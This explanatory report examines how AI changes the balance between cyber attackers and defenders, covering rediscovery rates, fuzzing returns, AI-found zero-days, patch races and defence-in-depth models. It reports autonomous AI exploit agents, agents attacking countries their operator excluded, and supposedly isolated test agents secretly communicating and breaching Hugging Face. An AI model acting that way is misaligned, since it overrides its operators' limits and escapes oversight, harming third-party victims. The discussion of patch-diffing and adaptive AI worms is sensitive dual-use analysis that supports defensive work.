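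These figures count only flaws that somebody made public. Two governments with secret stockpiles could have many more flaws in common without knowing it. The rediscovery rate also varies by product. It was 10.8% for Google's Chrome browser between 2009 and 2017, and 21.9% for its Android phone software in 2016 and 2017.

RAND's numbers allow a rough estimate of where defenders stood before AI. In Anderson's model, Paddy, the attacker, does best when defenders test enough in a year to find a typical flaw once. If a typical flaw took them 6.9 years to find, they were doing about a seventh of that testing. The 5.76% figure implies about a seventeenth. Either way, defenders were well below that level, so modest increases in searching by both sides would have helped attackers. To find 99% of flaws within a year, defenders would have needed roughly 30 to 80 times as much effective searching. Computing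 power could plausibly supply that, if more searching kept finding flaws at the same rate.

Shared tools could bring the turning point closer. Ablon and Bogart suggest that rediscovery was low partly because private and public researchers used different methods, and automatic testing often finds different flaws from people reading code. Ozment names similar tools as an obvious cause of rediscovery. If attackers and defenders use the same few AI models, their finds may overlap much more. Garfinkel and Dafoe calculate that this would favour the defender. In the ten-flaw example with five units of effort on each side, complete overlap would reduce the attacker's 2.5 zero-days to none.

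Researchers do not yet know how often separate AI searches find the same flaws. Two runs of one model can follow different paths, and an attacker could choose an unusual model or steer the search into neglected code. Such overlap helps a defender only if the defender searches first and fixes the flaws found.

### What a larger search finds

Fuzzing is a common way of using computing power to find flaws. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and checks for crashes. Google has run fuzzers on more than 25,000 machines since 2016, and by 2020 they had found about 16,000 bugs in Chrome alone.

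Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, estimated how extra machines affect the number of bugs found. They ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time, and then calculated what would have happened if the fuzzers had generated inputs faster. Twice the machines would find the same bugs in half the time. But finding each additional bug in the same time would require multiplying the number of machines, so the number of bugs would rise only with the logarithm of the computing power. The calculation assumed that the machines worked together without overhead, so real returns would be worse.

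In their hypothetical example, Google's 25,000 machines have stopped finding new bugs, so Google runs 2.5 million machines for a month, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker then runs the same fuzzer on 250 million machines, a hundred times as many as Google. By their law, the attacker would find at most five more critical bugs.

Anderson's second paper offers an explanation for this pattern. Some bugs are much easier to find than others, and testers find the easy ones first. After $t$ hours of testing and fixing, the chance that another hour turns up a new bug is roughly $K/t$, where $K$ depends on how good the code was to begin with. If a defender has tested for $D$ hours and an attacker then tests in the same way for $A$ hours, the number of bugs the attacker can expect to find that the defender missed is

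$$\int_{D}^{D+A}\frac{K}{t}\,dt = K\ln\!\left(1+\frac{A}{D}\right)$$

The attacker's expected haul depends on the two efforts only through their ratio. If AI makes everyone's testing a thousand times more productive, both $A$ and $D$ grow a thousandfold and the haul stays the same. Anderson reached the same conclusion about opening up a program's source code, which in the ideal case helps attackers and defenders equally.

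Anderson's two papers reach very different results because they make different assumptions about how hard bugs are to find. In the Paddy and Brian example, every bug is equally hard to find, so defenders reach saturation suddenly. When difficulty varies enormously, the balance between attackers and defenders barely changes as both sides grow, until they start to run out of even the hardest bugs. Garfinkel and Dafoe are right that a finite system still has a saturation point despite diminishing returns, but reaching it can take more resources than anyone could obtain.

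Fitting the formula to Böhme and Falk's hypothetical gives $K$ a value of about 1.1. An attacker who matches the defender's effort would then find, on average, 0.75 bugs that the defender missed. With a thousand times the defender's effort, the attacker would find about 7.5, and with a million times, about 15. That is very few for so much computing power, but the attacker may need only one exploitable bug. A defender who did ten times as much testing as the attacker would cut the expected number to 0.1.

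These curves describe one method applied repeatedly. Anderson notes that software can seem very reliable after one person has tested it at length, but a second person can then quickly find several bugs. A new kind of searcher starts again near the steep part of the curve, and recent AI models appear to have done so.

### What AI has found in real software

After its 2016 contest, DARPA held the AI Cyber Challenge. The competing systems found and patched real zero-days, according to *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025).

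In April 2026 Anthropic announced a much larger set of finds, saying that over a few weeks Claude Mythos Preview had identified thousands of zero-days, many of them critical, in every major operating system and web browser. The model found nearly all of them without human steering. According to Anthropic's technical account, many of the flaws were ten or twenty years old. The oldest was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, the system that Ozment had studied for signs of depletion. It dates from about 1999, within the period he examined, so experts had missed it for a quarter of a century.

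According to a summary by the website Artificial Intelligence Pulse (2026), the bug would have let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that answered ordinary internet connections. The thousand runs that found this bug and dozens of others cost less than $20,000, probably under $1,000 a bug. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used program for handling video. Böhme and Falk had run a fuzzer on FFmpeg in 2020, when the flaw was presumably already there.

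Anthropic sells the model, and outsiders could check only part of its claim. It published technical details for some flaws that already had patches. For some of the others it published a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that will let it prove later that it already had the details.

In June 2026 Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Anthropic researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) likewise write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that they were most worried by the model's ability to turn flaws into working attacks and chain them together.

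Getting better at exploiting flaws helps attackers more directly than getting better at finding them. A defender can fix a flaw without writing an exploit, but an attacker needs one. In RAND's collection, developing an exploit took a median of 22 days after the flaw was discovered, and one in ten took more than 90 days. If AI removes most of that work, attackers will be able to use flaws they would previously have left alone. Defenders also benefit, though less, because a working exploit shows that a reported flaw is real and worth fixing urgently.

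Defenders now have more reports than they can handle. According to Artificial Intelligence Pulse, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities when Anthropic announced the finds. Anderson had joked that Brian would send Microsoft so many bug reports that the company would start ignoring him. Guo and colleagues, writing before Mythos Preview, judged that defenders had not yet widely adopted AI for sorting and repairing flaws, and expected attackers to benefit more in the short term.

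### A defender's search of its own systems

Defenders know things about their own systems that attackers don't. AISI tested how much this helps by using several advanced models to look for flaws in its own research platform, which runs on a commercial cloud service. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes the two-week exercise, which used a copy of the live platform with no real users or data. The team looked for errors in the platform's setup as well as its code, and assumed that the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access.

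In one approach, a model reviewed the platform's source code. This approach was the easiest to start and produced the most reports of serious problems, but many were wrong or exaggerated. Some described trade-offs that the engineers had made deliberately, and others described weaknesses that another part of the code already protected against. Only experienced engineers who knew the platform could tell which reports mattered, and the approach took more of people's time than any other.

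The team also let a model probe the staging copy on its own, and had a security researcher direct a model while approving each action. Both approaches found the same unexpected route, which let an ordinary user reach other users' work and data in five steps. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found the route for under £150 in tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000. AISI has since fixed the error.

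The defender's knowledge was less useful for finding the route than for dealing with the reports. Reading the source code did not reveal the route, and an outsider with a stolen researcher's account could have probed the platform in much the same way, but only on the live system, where monitoring might have detected the probing. AISI could probe a copy as aggressively as it liked, and its engineers could recognise false alarms and repair real faults. A small organisation without such engineers could spend £150 on tokens and get reports that nobody there can assess.

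### How far defenders are from saturation

The 2026 finds are strong evidence that defenders had not already found nearly all the flaws in the major operating systems and browsers. A new model found thousands more in a few weeks, some for less than $1,000 each. These programs are among the most heavily searched in the world. Less popular software and organisations' own custom-built systems have had far less attention.

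In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, most software is probably still on the rising part of the curve, where attackers find more zero-days when both sides increase their searching equally. If flaws vary as widely in how hard they are to find as Böhme and Falk's results suggest, the curve may be nearly flat there, and the number of zero-days would depend more on the relative size of the two searches than on their total. In either case, an attacker with far more computing power than the defender has the advantage, and saturation is still some way off.

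Some programs will become secure sooner than others. A browser whose maker runs every new model on the code before release could become very hard to break, even for an attacker with many times the maker's computing power. Such an attacker would do better to search something that nobody has examined with comparable computing power, such as an old industrial controller or a hospital's record system. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations first so that they could search their software before attackers had a similar model. Early access helps only where someone reads the reports and writes the fixes, and by April 2026 developers had finished fewer than one in a hundred of the fixes.

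## The race between patches and attacks

A fix protects a machine only once the machine's owner installs it. Someone who finds a flaw usually reports it privately to the software's maker, who confirms the error, writes a fix and tests it. Both normally keep the details secret until an agreed date, often within 90 days of the report. The maker then publishes the patch with a notice describing the flaw, and the flaw becomes an n-day.

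Publishing a patch also helps attackers, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a program, and the lines that changed usually point to the error. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* likens this to a game of spot the difference. The work used to be slow and require skill. AI suits it well because it has to read only the two versions of the code and the maker's notes, instead of a whole program that may not contain a flaw. An operator therefore needs much less computing power to exploit an n-day than to discover a zero-day, and can work on the patches for many products at once.

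The problem mostly disappears when the maker also runs the software. ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) reports that large cloud companies often fix AI-found flaws directly in their live services without public notice. Installing the fix once then protects every customer, and outsiders never get the old and new versions to compare.

### Attacks with no person approving each step

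In early September 2026, the Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks malicious hackers, had not yet seen a fully autonomous chain of attack against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). On 16 November, the group announced in *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) that attackers had crossed "a significant threshold".

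Google's researchers found a server that its operator had left open to the internet. It held data stolen from victims and a system called exploit_agent, which was connected to several AI models. The system ran day and night, comparing popular website software before and after security fixes to work out what each fix had repaired. It then wrote an exploit and launched it at sites still running the old version, without a person approving any step. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) adds that a Russian-language comment in the settings described the system as a pilot, and that the operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education sites.

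A human attacker has to notice a patch, decide whether it is worth attention, write the exploit and choose targets, and any of these tasks can wait for days. If an automated system does them instead, the time defenders have to install the patch depends mainly on how fast the models work.

According to Help Net Security's *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations* (2026), an attacker in August built exploits for two newly disclosed flaws in PaperCut, a program offices use to manage printers. The attacker went from an empty workspace to a first real victim in under four hours, then left most of the remaining work to AI agents. The agents broke into 395 organisations in 48 countries, including 11 within 26 seconds. They gained full administrative control in only 12, and they also attacked organisations in countries the attacker had told them to avoid.

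Hindustan Times reports that a security firm saw an attacker hitting hundreds of organisations four days after these flaws were disclosed. A company that patched on the second day would have avoided those attacks, although other attackers were already using the flaws in late August.

Automated attackers also fail often, because their models sometimes invent details or even targets, and many of the exploits they write do not work. Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google, told Information Age (*Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*) that the wider reach of these campaigns would probably make up for a lower success rate.

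### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is the programming language behind about 70% of websites. In early August 2026, researchers at the firm Calif built working exploits for flaws that had been in PHP for more than a decade. They relied on both advanced AI models and their own expertise, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, which draws on reporting by WIRED. OpenAI and the Google-owned security company Wiz later found the flaws independently with AI tools.

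Some of the underlying errors were known in 2024, but people thought they were too complex to exploit. A Wiz researcher told WIRED that no attacker could have used the bug, "at least, not a human one". PHP's maintainers had also spent time debating how to fix the problem without breaking other people's extensions. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) notes that the PHP team has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors.

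PHP's maintainers planned to publish the fix on 22 October but released it a day early because the technical details leaked on 20 October, as IBTimes UK's *Hackers Launch Millions of Attacks as Critical PHP Flaws Threaten Websites Worldwide* describes. Amazon's honeypots, decoy machines that attract and record attacks, had logged attempts to exploit the flaws four days before the disclosure, and Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk* (2026) reports that Amazon could not say how those attackers had learned of the flaws.

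Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempts to exploit the PHP2Shell flaw in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the first 45 minutes after it, and millions by the next day. The UK took 32 government services offline, largely as a precaution while staff applied the update. On 23 October more than 34 million PHP installations were still vulnerable, according to figures from the scanning service Censys cited in Root.cz's *Miliony pokusů o zneužití chyby PHP2Shell, úspěšné napadení zatím nikdo nepotvrdil*.

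Very few of these attempts seem to have succeeded. Much of the traffic was scanning, and hundreds of exploits posted online did not work. The first successful attack that researchers confirmed was on a honeypot, which its owner had set up in a way that favoured attackers. The security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly said in Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* that he knew of no confirmed breaches, but that breaches usually come to light weeks or months later.

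Nobody has established that the attackers used AI. Researchers used it to find the flaws, build demonstration exploits and test the patches. Google thinks that AI models wrote the non-working exploits, but that does not show who or what made the millions of attempts.

Defenders benefited from the weeks of secrecy. About nine hours before the disclosure, Cloudflare put filters in place for all its customers, including non-paying ones, and these could block many attacks on sites that had not yet patched. Attackers soon began altering their requests to get past the filters, so the filters gave sites more time to patch but could not replace the patch.

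### How long defenders have

In October 2026 a US government database was receiving between 9,000 and 15,000 newly disclosed flaws a month. According to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), Google's analysts counted 5,045 disclosures in January and 10,740 in August, and saw attacks on only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed over those eight months. But the number of exploited flaws is rising, from 127 in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026.

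Google's analysts attribute most of this rise to n-days and think AI may have made them easier to exploit. The security company Rapid7 found AI playing an operational part in only 8% of the threat reports it tracked in the third quarter of 2026 (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). In the documented cases, people still chose the targets. A researcher at the security company VulnCheck told Poireault (2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*) that AI had so far helped more with finding flaws than with exploiting them.

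When attackers do use a flaw, they move quickly. Rapid7 found that they attacked serious flaws an average of three days after disclosure. CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) covers 332 exploited flaws that the company tracked from late 2024 to mid-2026. Attackers used 36% of them within a day of publication, another 27% within a week and another 22% within a month. Of 884 flaws first exploited in 2025 that VulnCheck examined, attackers had used 29% on or before the day of publication, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026).

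All three companies counted only flaws that attackers were caught using, so the figures do not describe a typical flaw. They also measure the time until the first attack anywhere, and most owners have longer than that to patch. CrowdSec saw 887 internet addresses trying to exploit one widely publicised flaw, React2Shell, in the first four days, and more than 308,000 between then and the end of May. Someone who patched on the fourth day was protected from nearly all of them, although CrowdSec considers the earliest attackers the most dangerous.

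Defenders are much slower. The security company Synack put the average time to fix a vulnerability at 38 days in 2025, down from 63 in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI shrinks vulnerability exploitation window to hours* (2026). Governments want much faster fixes. Since June 2026, US federal agencies have had 72 hours to fix the most dangerous flaws on machines exposed to the internet. India's computer-emergency agency has asked organisations to take no more than 12 hours, where feasible, to fix flaws that attackers are already using.

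### What AI-written fixes leave undone

AI systems can now write many of the fixes. For the 2025 final of its AI Cyber Challenge, DARPA planted flaws in 54 million lines of code. The competing systems found 77% of these flaws and patched 61%, or about four in five of those they found. The figures are only a rough guide to what AI can repair in real software today, because the flaws were planted and models have improved since.

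Writing patches quickly helps most before publication. If makers repair flaws faster, attackers have less time to find and use them as zero-days, and the backlog of reports shrinks. But owners cannot install a patch until the maker publishes it, and attackers can start studying it at the same moment. Writing the fix in an hour instead of a month does not shorten the time between publication and installation.

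Owners have good reasons to delay installing a patch. They need to check that it does not break other software that depends on the program. Installing it may mean restarting a machine that a hospital or factory is using. Suppose a company spends eight days testing a patch and then 30 days waiting for a time when it can shut the system down. If it had enough computing power to test the patch on hundreds of copies of its systems at once, it might cut the testing to an hour, but it would still have to wait the 30 days.

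Releasing patches in a hurry can also cause harm. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed appointments. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. The update was meant to help detect attacks, not to fix a flaw, but a bad patch that every customer installed within an hour could do the same damage. Makers can reduce the risk by sending an update to a few machines first, but this takes time.

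Some equipment never gets a fix. When the flaws became public, about 73% of PHP installations were running unsupported versions. PHP's maintainers made an exception and issued fixes for a few of these versions, but not for 7.3 or earlier. PHP also runs inside network appliances and other devices whose owners may not know it is there. Danfoss, which makes refrigeration controllers, said that most of its systems that failed during cyberattacks on French supermarkets in October 2026 were older models that no longer received patches.

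### Whether attackers have the advantage for now

The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, made a more general version of this argument in *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026). Attackers can reduce the steps and time needed for work such as finding flaws, writing exploits and deceiving people. Defenders' work is harder to speed up because they have to check alerts, coordinate several teams and install patches without disrupting services. The National Academies therefore expect AI to favour attackers in the near term.

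Rapid7 (2026) found that the average time from a serious flaw's publication to its appearance on the US government's list of exploited flaws fell from 61 days to 28.5 in 2025. Synack found that the average repair time fell from 63 days to 38. Attackers and defenders both got faster, but defenders went from about two days behind to more than nine. The comparison is rough because the two companies measured different sets of flaws.

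The table compares three patching speeds. The second column uses CrowdSec's data. The others assume that an attack arrives five days after publication, the median in Rapid7's data for 2025, or four hours after it, roughly the time the PaperCut attacker needed to reach a first victim.

| Time to install the patch | Exploited flaws that attackers reached first | Exposure if the attack comes after five days | Exposure if the attack comes after four hours |
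|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 85% | 25 days | 29 days and 20 hours |
| 1 day | 36% | None | 20 hours |
| 1 hour | 36% at most | None | None |

Faster attacks make little difference to the organisation that patches monthly. It was already exposed for 25 days, and an attacker who is 30 times faster adds fewer than five days to that. The difference is much greater for the organisation that patches daily, which was safe from the slower attacker but is now exposed for most of a day. Patching within an hour still protects against both attackers, but not against anyone who knew of the flaw before it was published, as some of the PHP attackers did.

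An operator with very large computing power could also attack many more flaws. If an attempt to turn one disclosed flaw into an exploit cost $168, the price of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, an operator could try all 10,740 flaws disclosed in August for about $1.8 million. Most of the exploits would be useless, because the flaws are minor or few people run the software. But organisations cope with thousands of disclosures a month by first patching the few that attackers seem likely to use, and that becomes harder if an attacker can try every flaw.

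The advantage could later shift to defenders. The National Academies describe a future in which defenders' AI systems continuously check their own networks, repair flaws and respond to attacks, using knowledge of those networks that outsiders lack. Software would update itself, and temporary filters would protect machines during the hours when their owners can't restart them. Cloud services already work much like this, and browsers and phones come close, but old industrial equipment does not. Once a maker stops issuing patches, every newly published flaw in a device stays open until the owner replaces the device or disconnects it from the network.

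## Many attempts against layered defences

An attack that usually fails can still be dangerous if the attacker can repeat it many times. In April, Claude Mythos Preview took over AISI's simulated company network in 3 of 10 runs. If each run has a 30% chance of success regardless of how the others turn out, the chance that ten runs all fail is $0.7^{10}$, or 2.8%, so at least one succeeds 97% of the time. With a million runs, an attack that works once in 100,000 tries is almost certain to succeed at least once.

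Security engineers call the use of several barriers defence in depth. An attacker with very large computing power can make many more attempts, and a defender can add barriers. The result depends on how independent the attempts are of one another and how independent the barriers are.

### Why copies fail together

Long before AI hackers existed, attackers could repeat an attack millions of times using worms, which are programs that copy themselves from one machine to the next, or botnets, which are large groups of hijacked machines under one attacker's control. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, observes that such attacks typically all succeed or all fail against a given target, because every copy tries the same technique. The WannaCry worm of 2017 encrypted hundreds of thousands of machines and disrupted Britain's National Health Service, but it relied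 on a flaw for which a patch had been available for months. Later copies were no more likely than the first to infect a machine with that patch.

An AI hacker can try something different each time. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental worm that used an AI model to work out a new attack for each machine. The researchers ran it 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines that they had given common weaknesses. On average it gained high-level access to 23 machines and copied itself to 20. Fixing any single weakness would not have stopped it. The researchers deliberately left out features that would have hidden the worm, so it would have been easier to catch than a criminal's version.

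Some AI agents vary their attempts much more than others. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, had four older or smaller models attack the same deliberately weak server 100 times each. The models broke into all three of the server's services in between 25 and 85 of their 100 runs. Among the three models run at the same randomness setting, the most varied followed 98 different sequences of attack stages and the least varied followed 48. The least varied model also succeeded most often, so variety alone does not make an attacker effective.

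Attempts that look different can still fail for the same reason. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on finding and repairing flaws in 250 software projects. The best agent succeeded in 67.1% of single attempts. If every project were equally hard and the attempts independent, at least one of four attempts would succeed 98.8% of the time, but the actual rate was 79.2%. Together, the three leading agents repaired 226 projects at least once, compared with 198 for the best agent alone, although they also had three times as many attempts. These were repair tasks, but an operator of AI hackers might gain in the same way from using several different models.

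Differences in difficulty explain this kind of shortfall. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that, on any one problem, the chance that every independent attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. Averaged over many problems, it shrinks much more slowly, because some are very hard. Suppose an attack works 60% of the time on half of all networks and never works on the rest. Its average success rate is 30%, the same as Mythos Preview's in April. But the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds on a randomly chosen network is only about 50%, and a million attempts do no better.

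### Barriers that block

Lohn's model starts from fully independent attempts. Each barrier either stops an attempt or fails to, and an attempt succeeds only if every barrier fails:

$$L = 1-(1-p^n)^N$$

Suppose an attempt must pass $n$ barriers, and each barrier has a chance $p$ of failing to stop it. The chance that one attempt passes all the barriers is $p^n$, so the chance that all $N$ attempts fail is $(1-p^n)^N$. The likelihood that at least one attempt gets through is therefore $L = 1-(1-p^n)^N$.

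Lohn's example uses weak barriers that each fail 43% of the time. Ten of them keep the chance of a breach at about 0.1% when the attacker makes only five attempts.

| Barriers, each failing 43% of the time | Breach with 5 attempts | Breach with 5,000 attempts | Breach with 5 million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 66% | Certain |
| 20 | Under 0.01% | 0.02% | 21% |
| 27 | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% | 0.06% |

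Offsetting a millionfold rise in attempts therefore takes about 17 more barriers, or six if each barrier failed only 10% of the time. When a breach is unlikely, $L$ is roughly $Np^n$, so each additional barrier offsets a rise in attempts by a factor of $1/p$, which is 2.3 for the weak barriers and ten for the stronger ones.

The defender could also keep the same ten barriers but cut each one's failure rate from 43% to about 11%, which would offset the millionfold rise. But attackers gain just as much from getting better. If a new model doubles the chance of passing each of ten barriers, the chance of passing all ten rises by a factor of $2^{10}$, which has the same effect as making about a thousand times as many attempts.

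Lohn gives every barrier the same failure rate because, for a given average rate, equal barriers let the most attempts through. Two barriers that each fail 50% of the time let through 25% of attempts, while two that fail 10% and 90% of the time let through 9%.

These results depend on having many barriers, and some systems have few. Lohn mentions public websites, which may have only a filter and some checks on what visitors type. If two such barriers each fail 10% of the time, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts gets through both. Each added barrier may also slow down work or annoy users.

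### Barriers that delay

For barriers that only have to hold an intruder up until someone notices, Lohn replaces $p$ with $e^{-\lambda\tau}$, the chance that an intruder gets past a barrier before the defender detects the intrusion:

$$L = 1-(1-e^{-\lambda\tau n})^N$$

The defender detects intruders at a rate $\lambda$, and an intruder needs time $\tau$ to overcome one barrier. If detection takes a day on average and so does each barrier, then $\lambda\tau$ is 1 and the intruder passes each barrier unnoticed 37% of the time. The chance of passing ten barriers unnoticed is about 1 in 22,000.

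If AI speeds up attack and detection equally, $\lambda\tau$ and the chance that a single attempt succeeds stay the same, but the attacker can make more attempts in the same period. If $\lambda\tau$ is 1, about 14 more barriers would offset a millionfold rise in attempts.

A change in relative speed weakens the defence more. If attackers become twice as fast and defenders do not, $\lambda\tau$ falls to 0.5 and the intruder passes each barrier 61% of the time. The chance of passing ten barriers rises to about 1 in 150, and the defender would need 20 barriers to bring it back to 1 in 22,000.

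### Attackers that learn

An AI hacker can also remember what worked. In the last version of Lohn's model, a barrier that an attacker has broken stays broken for that attacker. Each failed attempt gives the defender a chance to detect the attacker. If the defender does, it removes the attacker and repairs all the broken barriers, for example by resetting passwords and installing patches.

In this version $p$ is the chance that a single try breaks a barrier, so an attacker fails an average of $(1-p)/p$ times at each one. Let $d$ be the chance that the defender detects any given failed try, and $N_A$ the number of separate attackers. The likelihood of at least one breach is then

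$$L = 1-\left(1-(1-d)^{n(1-p)/p}\right)^{N_A}$$

If $p$ and $d$ are small, Lohn shows that the defence is viable only when

$$\frac{nd}{p}-\ln(N_A) > 1$$

and in practice the left side should exceed 1 by a few. The number of attackers matters only through its logarithm, which is 11.5 for 100,000 attackers and 20.7 for a billion.

Lohn considers a case with 100,000 attackers and 15 barriers. Each barrier takes an average of 20 tries to break, and the defender detects 5% of tries. An average attacker fails 19 times at each barrier, or 285 times in all, and has about a 1 in 2.2 million chance of going unnoticed. The chance that any of the 100,000 gets through is under 5%. But if the detection rate halves to 2.5%, each attacker's chance rises to about 1 in 1,400 and a breach is nearly certain.

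This calculation gives every attacker average luck. In practice, some attackers will break a barrier on the first or second try, leaving the defender few chances to notice them, and a group of 100,000 will include many like that. Allowing for luck, the chance that an attacker breaks one barrier unnoticed is

$$\frac{p}{1-(1-p)(1-d)}$$

In Lohn's example, each attacker has a 51% chance of passing any one barrier, and so about a 1 in 22,000 chance of passing all 15. With 100,000 attackers, at least one is 99% likely to get through.

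| Barriers | Detection per failed try | Chance of a breach with average luck | Chance of a breach when luck varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2.5% | Nearly certain | Nearly certain |
| 15 | 5% | 4% | 99% |
| 15 | 10% | Under 0.001% | 1% |
| 22 | 5% | 0.005% | 4% |

Lohn's broader conclusion still holds after the correction. Seven more barriers bring the risk back to about 4%, and another four would offset a rise from 100,000 attackers to a million. But a defender who relied on the original figures would have far too few barriers.

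If nobody is watching, $d$ is zero and a learning attacker eventually gets past any number of breakable barriers. Zero Energy, which had no security staff, was close to this case, and extra barriers there would mostly have slowed the attack.

### When one failure opens several barriers

Lohn multiplies the barriers' failure rates together, which is correct only if the barriers fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, studied this assumption using research on safety systems that combine several separately written programs. They warned that claims of independence are "rarely (if ever) correct". For two barriers, A and B, the chance that both fail against the next attack is

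$$Q_A Q_B + \mathrm{cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B)$$

$Q_A$ and $Q_B$ are the barriers' overall failure rates, and $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are their chances of failing against a given attack. The second term, the covariance, is positive when attacks that get past one barrier also tend to get past the other.

Suppose two intrusion detectors each miss 10% of attacks. If their misses were independent, 1% of attacks would get past both. Now suppose that one attack in ten is unusual, and that each detector misses 5% of ordinary attacks and 55% of unusual ones, independently within each type. Each detector still misses 10% overall, but 3.25% of attacks now get past both, more than three times as many.

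The worst case is a single failure that opens every barrier, such as a stolen administrator's password or a flaw in software that all the barriers depend on. If one attempt in 10,000 finds such a failure, adding barriers cannot reduce an attempt's chance of success below 1 in 10,000. An operator who makes 100,000 independent attempts would expect about ten successes. Shared failures that are too rare to worry about with a few human attackers therefore matter when the attacker has very large computing power. The router error in Zero Energy was a partial failure of this kind.

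Littlewood and Strigini still thought layers were worthwhile. In experiments, systems that combined different programs were much more reliable than single programs, though less reliable than if the programs had failed independently. The covariance can even be negative if defenders choose each barrier for its strength against the attacks most likely to get past the others. A defender who uses the same AI model to run several barriers risks a positive covariance, because an attacker who learns to fool that model may get past all of them.

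### Attackers that cooperate or go elsewhere

Lohn assumes that attackers do not share what they learn, since defenders might be listening. That is plausible for rival criminals, but one operator running 100,000 agents could let them share discoveries privately. If a barrier that one agent breaks stays broken for all of them, the group would get past the 15 barriers in Lohn's example after only about 285 failed tries. At a 5% detection rate, the defender would catch about 14 agents, but the others could continue. The defence would hold only if the defender used those detections to find and repair the broken barriers before the remaining agents got through.

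Such cooperation has already happened. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

Lohn also leaves out an effect that helps defenders. When a defender resets a password or patches a program in response to one attacker, every other attacker who relied on that password or flaw loses access too.

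The model also assumes a single target, but many attackers will accept any victim. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud business, describes a Russian-speaking criminal or small group that used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 network-security devices in over 55 countries. The attackers had limited skills and relied on weak passwords. When they met stronger defences, they "simply moved on to softer targets".

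Suppose an attacker can make a million independent attempts against 10,000 companies. Of these companies, 9,900 have ten barriers and 100 have only three, and each barrier fails 10% of the time. If the attacker makes all of the attempts on one company with ten barriers, the chance of any success is 1 in 10,000. If the attacker instead makes 100 attempts on every company, without knowing which are weak, we can expect about ten of the weak ones to be breached. Defence in depth can protect the companies that have it, but the attacker can still breach others.

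### More barriers or fewer paths

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026), published by an industry association, uses nearly the same algebra as Lohn but emphasises the attacker's advantage. Its formula counts paths, the different routes an intruder could take to a goal:

$$P = 1-\prod_{\text{paths}}\left(1-\prod_{\text{layers}} b\right)$$

$P$ is the chance that at least one path works, and $b$ is the chance of getting past a given layer. Each path in this formula corresponds to an attempt in Lohn's formula. With 100 paths of three layers that each fail 10% of the time, the chance of a breach is 9.5%.

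Lohn stresses that the protection from extra layers multiplies. The Cloud Security Alliance stresses that extra paths and goals multiply the attacker's chances, so it wants defenders to remove paths before they strengthen the layers on those that remain. Adding layers and removing paths can work equally well. In the example with 100 paths, adding a fourth layer to every path reduces the chance of a breach to 1%, and so does removing 90 of the paths.

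Defenders do not always know about every path, however. If a defender adds ten layers to 99 of the paths and overlooks the last one, an attacker who tries each path once has about a 0.1% chance of getting in. An attacker who can make 10,000 independent attempts on each path will almost certainly get in through the overlooked one, and the extra layers on the other 99 make no difference.

One of the Cloud Security Alliance's own examples has the same problem. An attacker can reach a company's customer data directly, with a one-in-a-billion chance of success per attempt, or through a developer's poorly protected personal computer, with a 0.045% chance. After 10,000 independent attempts through the developer's computer, the attacker has a 99% chance of having succeeded at least once. Lohn's reassuring result therefore applies only if the defender has put enough barriers on every path, including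 paths nobody has thought of.

The Cloud Security Alliance describes its numbers as illustrative and acknowledges that the same failure can affect several layers. It adds that shared dependencies can help defenders, since one measure, such as a second proof of identity at login, may protect many paths at once.

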